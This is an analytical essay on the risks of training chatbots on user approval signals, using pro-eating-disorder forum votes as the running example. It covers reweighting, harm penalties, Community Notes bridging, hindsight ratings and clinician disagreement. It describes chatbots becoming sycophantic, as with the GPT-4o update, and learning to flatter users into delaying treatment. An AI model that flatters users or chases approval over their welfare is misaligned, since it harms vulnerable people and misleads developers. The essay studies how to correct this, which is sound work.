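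Suppose the member whose family wants her to see a doctor asks a chatbot instead of the forum. Only she would rate the answer. She knows her situation better than the forum's voters do, but she also has the most reason to welcome permission to wait. In the forum, another member could reply that she should go, but if the chatbot tells her to wait, there may be nobody else in the conversation to object.

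A harmful preference might also be easier to spot in the forum. If most members vote for comforting replies, a clinician who reads the top replies will soon notice. A chatbot's developer could miss the same preference in approval averaged over millions of users, because most of their questions are about work, recipes and homework. The developer would have to look separately at conversations about health or distress.

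The chatbot can also affect the ratings it gets later. A forum's old votes and the accepted replies that DGRO learns from stay the same however a model behaves. But after a single sycophantic chat, participants in Cheng and colleagues' study were more certain that they were right and more willing to return to the chatbot. If a developer keeps retraining on new feedback, some of the new ratings will come from people influenced by earlier answers. Social feeds that rank posts by engagement create a similar loop, except that a chatbot writes the content as well as choosing it.

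### The case for user feedback

Ignoring users would cause other problems, because they often find out things that a hired rater can't, such as whether a recipe worked or whether the advice suited their family. Han and colleagues point out that expert raters follow guidelines written by researchers and may not share ordinary users' goals. OpenAI still considers thumbs-down clicks useful because they usually mean that something went wrong. It also monitored user feedback, among other evidence, in the two days after it released the GPT-4o update, before withdrawing it.

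A user's next message may be more informative than a click. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), by researchers at ETH Zurich, MIT and the University of Zurich, trained models on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The researchers showed a model the user's follow-up message, which might complain about a mistake or a missed instruction, and measured how seeing it changed the answer the model would have given. They then trained the model to answer more as it would have after seeing the follow-up, but without being shown it. The model improved on standard tests of alignment and instruction following, and did not get worse at other tasks.

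That is good evidence that user feedback can improve a model without measurable harm to its other abilities. It doesn't rule out the kind of harm Cheng and colleagues found, because a person pleased with a flattering answer has no reason to complain in the next message. Meta's trial measured real users' reactions, but the safety and helpfulness scores fell in that trial.

### What developers say they optimise for

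After the GPT-4o update in 2025, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". A few days later, OpenAI added that it would treat problems with a model's personality or reliability as reasons to block a release, even if users liked the model in an A/B test. The Meta researchers, also writing in 2025, say the real goal is to give people "utility, delight, and trust", and suggest training on signals such as retention, engagement and trust in future.

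Sharma and colleagues note that companies now often also train models on artificial data based on written principles for how a model should behave, although human feedback still plays a central role.

Long-term satisfaction is a better target than a quick click because someone may like an answer today and regret it by next month. But it can diverge from users' welfare, as it did on r/proED. Retention is an even weaker guide because a person may return to a chatbot more often as she gets sicker. OpenAI did not explain in its statement how it would measure long-term satisfaction or whether it would check how users' lives had gone.

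## Can the approval signal be corrected?

Developers can only partly correct the approval signal. They can adjust for who voted, but that doesn't help if most members really prefer a harmful reply. They can also penalise replies that a clinician or a classifier recognises as harmful, but harmful replies that nobody detects go unpenalised. Researchers have also tried requiring approval from opposed groups and asking people again later, but the main tests of these methods come from fact-checking, politics and shopping.

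### Leaving out communities or posts

The simplest remedy is to exclude pro-ED forums from the training data. In the earlier example, 15 votes to 5 raised the share of harmful replies from 10% to 50%. Excluding the forum would prevent that increase, but the model would still give harmful replies 10% of the time, as it did before training on the votes. Pucci and colleagues tested ordinary models, which gave unsafe replies about food without special training on an eating disorder community.

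Dropping weaker sources doesn't guarantee safety either. WorldPM left out Reddit and Quora, but its largest reward model still didn't get consistently better at recognising unsafe answers.

Choosing communities by what they call themselves is also unreliable. *Blurring the Boundaries* found harmful material under recovery tags, so a developer who kept only self-described recovery communities could still collect a lot of it.

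Filtering individual posts is more precise, but the filter has to recognise the harmful ones. Suppose it catches half the harmful replies in the example and drops every comparison that includes them. The model still learns from the other half and gives harmful replies about 36% of the time. A filter on a pro-ED forum might also remove open encouragement to stay ill but leave gentle reassurance that treatment can wait. Filtering similarly made the manipulation subtler in Williams and colleagues' booking task.

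### Reweighting the voters

A developer who knows how often each group votes can give more weight to votes from groups that vote less. In the example, dividing each group's votes by its voting rate gives 15/0.3 = 50 readers on one side and 5/0.1 = 50 on the other. This corrects for unequal turnout, but it only returns the harmful reply to its starting 10%, so the model is no safer than before training.

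Now suppose 75 of the 100 readers prefer the harmful reply and everyone votes at the same rate of 20%. The vote is again 15 to 5. Every vote should get equal weight in this case, so reweighting changes nothing and the model gives the harmful reply 50% of the time.

The vote counts are identical in the two cases, so a developer can't use them to tell which correction is right. Surveying a random sample of readers, including those who never vote, would help, but it would still miss people who had already left. A developer who wrongly assumed unequal turnout in the second case would reduce harmful replies to 10% by misrepresenting what members wanted, so a more accurate picture of a community can produce a more dangerous model.

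### Penalising harmful replies

A developer can instead score harm separately and subtract a penalty from the approval reward:

r′(y) = r(y) − c · h(y)

Here r(y) is the reward learned from votes, h(y) is 1 if a detector flags the reply as harmful and 0 otherwise, and c is the size of the penalty. In the example, approval gives the harmful reply a reward advantage of ln 3. A penalty of 2 ln 3, or about 2.2, turns that into a disadvantage of ln 3. With β = 0.5, training then divides the harmful reply's starting odds of 1/9 by 9 instead of multiplying them by 9. The new odds are 1/81, so the model gives the harmful reply about 1% of the time.

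That result requires perfect detection. If half of the harmful replies are disguised and escape the detector, the calculation changes:

1. Undetected harmful replies start at 5% of answers. Approval multiplies their weight by 9, from 5 to 45.
2. Detected harmful replies also start at 5%. The penalty outweighs approval and cuts their weight from 5 to about 0.6.
3. Supportive replies keep their weight of 90.
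4. The weights add up to about 135.6, of which 45.6 belong to harmful replies, so about 34% of the model's answers are harmful.

Almost all of those answers are of the disguised kind. The table compares the corrections so far, all with β = 0.5.

| Correction | Harmful answers after training |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Reweighting, if readers are evenly split | 10% |
| Reweighting, if 75% of readers prefer the harmful reply | 50% |
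| Penalty, with every harmful reply detected | 1% |
| Penalty, with 90% detected | 10% |
| Penalty, with half detected | 34% |
| Reweighting and penalty, with half detected and readers evenly split | 5% |

Real models would probably not keep the two kinds of harmful reply so separate. A penalty on open encouragement might also make disguised encouragement less likely, or approval of disguised encouragement might make open encouragement more likely.

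A fixed penalty can also be too small. If the training data records only which reply won each thread, the same 75% support can produce a reward gap of about 5.5, as in the earlier example. With a penalty of 2.2, the model would still give the harmful reply about 99% of the time, even with perfect detection. Something similar may have happened on a smaller scale in Han and colleagues' trial at Meta, where training on hearts lowered safety scores despite a separate safety reward.

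A rule that rejects every flagged reply, however popular, would solve this problem, but it would miss harmful replies that weren't flagged. If half of the harmful replies in the 15-to-5 example went unflagged, harmful replies would still make up a third of the model's answers.

Developers can also write down principles and have a language model judge answers against them. Gerard and Volkova object that this moves the difficulty to writing the principles, and assumes that somebody can state a community's norms in advance. Even a rule that sounds clear, such as one against encouraging people to delay treatment, can be hard to apply. The comforting reply to the member whose family wants her to see a doctor says she need not change anything until she feels ready. It never tells her to delay, so the judge has to work out what the reply means for someone who is getting worse.

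### Requiring approval from people who usually disagree

Bridging gives more weight to approval from people who usually disagree with one another. Suppose 80 of a forum's 100 members usually favour comfort and 20 usually favour treatment advice. A purely comforting reply wins approval from 74 people, 72 of the 80 and 2 of the 20. A reply that comforts the member and also suggests a doctor wins approval from 60 people, 48 of the 80 and 12 of the 20. The purely comforting reply wins on a simple count, but the mixed reply wins by 60% to 50% when the two groups' approval rates are averaged, which is a crude form of bridging.

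The best-known working system is Community Notes, in which users of X (formerly Twitter) write notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and rate one another's notes. Since 28 February 2022, X has used a model that predicts each rating roughly as:

rating = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) · f(note)

The term μ is the general level of ratings, i(rater) is how generous a rater is, and i(note) is how helpful a note seems regardless of viewpoint. The software uses past ratings to estimate the two f terms, which place raters and notes on a single line of disagreement. If a rater and a note are on the same side, the product of their f terms is positive and accounts for some of the approval, so less of it counts towards i(note). In the basic version, X publishes a note if i(note) reaches about 0.4 and the note doesn't lean too far to either side.

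Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared 8,805 notes from before and after the change. Raters became less clearly divided into two opposing groups, although the share of negative interactions between them rose from 32% to 39%. The new system also reached a decision on fewer notes than a majority rule would have.

It is less clear that the notes improved. Ten evaluators judged 80 notes from each period, and the average score rose from 15.5 to 28.8, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.155). Neither was the change in the model's estimates of helpfulness. X was also attracting new contributors at the time, so the new rule may not explain all the changes in how people behaved.

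Bridging also depends on which disagreement the software measures. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) analysed 212.9 million ratings and found a second line of disagreement that was largely independent of left and right. They interpret it as trust in institutions, such as public health agencies. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided people politically, X had published 71.5% of those closest to neutral on this second line, but only 11.7% of those furthest from neutral. Some of the unpublished notes may simply have been less helpful.

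This pattern could recur on eating disorder forums, where members may differ in how far they trust doctors. Advice to seek treatment could divide them along that line, and a bridging system might hold it back for lack of broad support. The system might also promote a dangerous reply that both sides like. If the people who favour treatment have left, the system has no opposing group whose approval it can require.

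Bridging can fail even when both groups are present. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), Truong, Wu and colleagues ran X's published code on simulated raters. When every rater judged every note, the system withheld 1.3% of the helpful notes. With ratings as sparse as X's real ones, it withheld more than 40% in every condition they tried. When about 12% of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, the system published none of them.

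To prevent this, X's software removes raters who often disagree with the final decisions. In simulations, this safeguard worked while bad raters were rare but failed once there were enough of them to shift the consensus. In a pro-ED forum, the same safeguard could remove the few members who object to harmful replies. The simulations used simplified raters, and X now runs additional models, so the exact percentages may not apply to the live system.

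Some developers already train models on this kind of approval. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De et al., 2025) proposes using ratings from people with diverse viewpoints to teach models to write better notes, a method it calls "Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback". *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter et al., 2026) describes a working system that includes a version of the Grok model with extra training on Community Notes data. In June 2026 the system wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that raters found helpful enough to publish.

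Those figures don't show how much the training helped, because the system also chooses which posts to write about, rejects weak drafts and deletes notes that get poor early ratings. Success is also measured by the same kind of approval that the model trained on, so the comparison can't reveal a harm that raters on both sides overlook.

A large field experiment gives little reason to expect bridging to improve people's health. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues randomly assigned 9,386 people to their usual social media feeds or to one of five alternatives, for up to six months around the 2024 US election. One alternative replaced political posts with others that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. That feed alone did not significantly reduce hostility between the parties. The five alternatives together reduced it by 0.027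 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers found no effect on well-being. The experiment changed feeds only on desktop computers, and most people use social media on their phones, so a platform-wide change could have a larger effect.

### Asking people again later

Platforms can also use signals other than engagement, such as survey answers. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports on a workshop of 18 people from platforms, universities and a research institute. It concludes that such signals could improve outcomes for platforms and society, but that it is hard to collect enough good data. These conclusions are informed opinions based on practical experience, not results from testing a particular signal.

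One promising signal is what people think of an answer once they know how things turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, point out that someone who rates advice immediately has to predict its consequences. A model can raise its rating by making that prediction too hopeful. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, delays the rating:

1. A simulated user asks a chatbot for advice and makes a decision.
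2. Another model simulates what happens as a result.
3. An evaluator sees the outcome and then rates the advice.
4. The developer trains the chatbot on these later ratings.

The researchers trained one shopping assistant on immediate ratings and another on ratings given after the outcome, with a larger language model playing the customers. They then recruited 200 people to choose products whose features they could learn about only from an assistant. In the table, "true utility" is −1 if someone bought an unsuitable product and 0 if they bought nothing. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price available divided by the price paid.

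| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two assistants almost equally at first, so a developer who looked only at immediate ratings would have missed the difference. This is strong evidence that later ratings can reveal problems that early ones miss. However, the effect of putting off treatment may take months to appear and is hard to separate from everything else in a person's life, whereas a shopper can check at once whether a television has the right resolution.

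The people most harmed may also be the least likely to answer. Suppose a comforting reply reaches 100 people, of whom 60 get worse and 40 don't. A month later, 10% of those who got worse answer a survey, compared with 50% of the others. The developer hears from 6 people who got worse and 20 who didn't, so 77% of the answers come from the 40% who didn't get worse.

Simulating the outcome avoids missing answers and exposes nobody to harm, but the simulation has to be accurate. Liang and colleagues argue that its errors don't depend on what the chatbot says, so the chatbot has no incentive to distort the prediction. The errors can still be biased in one direction. If the simulating model predicts that delaying treatment usually does no harm, its outcomes will favour replies that encourage delay.

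Hindsight also can't correct an opinion that someone still holds, as the members who petitioned to save their forums did. A developer would therefore need to ask both whether people were satisfied and how their health had changed.

### How far experts agree

Clinicians know more than most voters about what might make an illness worse, but they don't always agree. The two specialists who labelled eating disorder tweets for Chu and colleagues agreed only moderately on which were harmful, with an agreement score of 0.45. If each had called half the tweets harmful, that score would mean they agreed on about 73% of them. They agreed better on what kind of harm a tweet contained (0.62).

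Chu and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to some unclear definitions, since they were still developing their categories of harm with psychologists and clinicians. The other reason they give is that some posts look harmless but subtly make dangerous behaviour seem normal, or include details that could upset a vulnerable reader. Clearer definitions might resolve some of the disagreement, but two specialists could still differ over how a particular reader would react.

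*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) found deeper disagreement among three psychiatrists. They rated 360 answers from four language models to invented messages about mental health, scoring eight qualities, including empathy and potential harm, from 1 to 5. They had trained together for 90 minutes and used the same written guide. The reliability of a single psychiatrist's ratings ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and anything below 0.40 counts as poor. Averaging all three psychiatrists' ratings raised reliability to between 0.22 and 0.56.

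The psychiatrists disagreed more about answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts or self-harm than about those that risked reinforcing a distorted body image. Their ratings differed from the group's average by 0.60 points for suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.47 for body image.

Interviews suggested that the three psychiatrists were applying different standards. One asked first whether an answer could hurt someone. Another worried about an answer "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat". The third put cultural context first and wanted the model to state explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. On the scale for boundaries and disclaimers, this third psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. The psychiatrist who put safety first gave 163 of those answers a 4, and averaging the two scores to 3 would represent neither view.

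Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common such differences are. Most of the answers also scored fairly well, and reliability tends to be low when answers differ little in quality. The psychiatrists might have agreed more about replies from a pro-ED forum, where some of the danger is obvious. The harm ratings are also hard to interpret because the paper describes 5 on the harm scales as the best score in one place and as the most harmful in another.

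Developers who use several experts must also decide how many have to object before a penalty applies. Suppose three experts each flag 70% of harmful replies and wrongly flag 10% of supportive ones, and their mistakes are independent. The table applies the earlier penalty of 2 ln 3 to the 15-to-5 example.

| Who must flag a reply | Harmful replies caught | Supportive replies wrongly penalised | Harmful answers after training |
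|---|---|---|---|
| Any one expert | 97% | 27% | 5% |
| At least two | 78% | 3% | 19% |
| All three | 34% | 0.1% | 40% |

The strictest rule produces the safest model but penalises more than a quarter of the supportive replies. More expert labels would improve these estimates, but they wouldn't determine how much peer support is worth losing to prevent a harmful answer.

### Who should set the standard?

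There is good reason to give community members a say in correcting the signal. They wrote the data, they know what their words mean, and they lose most when an outsider mistakes support for promotion of harm. A detector that treated insider language as a sign of harm would also penalise talk of recovery, and a model trained with it might learn to answer distress with impersonal referrals.

Gerard and Volkova call for openness about how developers use a community's data, ways to give feedback and opt out where feasible, and continued human oversight. They also ask who can speak for a community. Its most active members and moderators are the easiest to consult, but silent readers and former members may want something different. A vote on whether to allow training could have the same turnout problem as the votes on replies.

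The case for clinical limits is that a community's consent doesn't make a harmful reply safe. An eating disorder can affect how people judge their own condition, so members may sincerely approve of replies that keep them ill. The trained model may also talk to people who never joined the forum, including children, and members can't accept the risk on their behalf. Clinicians also see people who left the forum or became too ill to post, and the data doesn't include their votes.

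These two claims conflict less if they cover different decisions. Members could decide whether a developer may use their conversations. They could also help decide how a model should talk about the illness and help judge when a referral feels dismissive. Clinicians could set a short list of limits that approval cannot override, such as a ban on encouraging someone to avoid urgent care. Members could challenge limits that block ordinary support, and clinicians would have to explain those limits.

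This arrangement would still leave hard cases. A member may say that she isn't ready for treatment and ask only for company. One clinician might want every reply to mention a doctor, while another might fear that this would end the conversation. Jafari and colleagues recommend training methods that preserve such disagreements instead of averaging them. A developer could then see which replies are disputed, but somebody would still have to choose what the model says.

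### Learning from approval without copying it

Approval data can be useful even when it shouldn't set a model's goals. Gerard and Volkova say their own method should be treated as "an analytical instrument", not as ready to deploy, unless there is community consent, proper governance and some means of redress. Researchers could use it to study which replies a forum tends to accept, how its norms change, and where they conflict with clinical advice.

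The same data could improve the detector. In the 15-to-5 example, raising detection from 50% to 90% of harmful replies cuts harmful answers from 34% to 10%. Clinicians could start with the most popular replies, because a model trained on votes would be most likely to copy those. They could label the harmful ones, including those in insider language, and a developer could train a classifier on the labels. Votes would then be used to choose which replies to review first, but would not add to a reply's reward. Clinicians would also need to check a random sample, since a dangerous reply with few votes can still hurt someone.

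Detection also has risks. Chu and colleagues argue that people who expect psychological monitoring may censor themselves or leave, which would damage the trust that makes peer support possible. A model of a whole community can also misrepresent its minorities, including members who are trying to recover. Chu and colleagues recommend that human moderators review the model's decisions, especially when its confidence is low.
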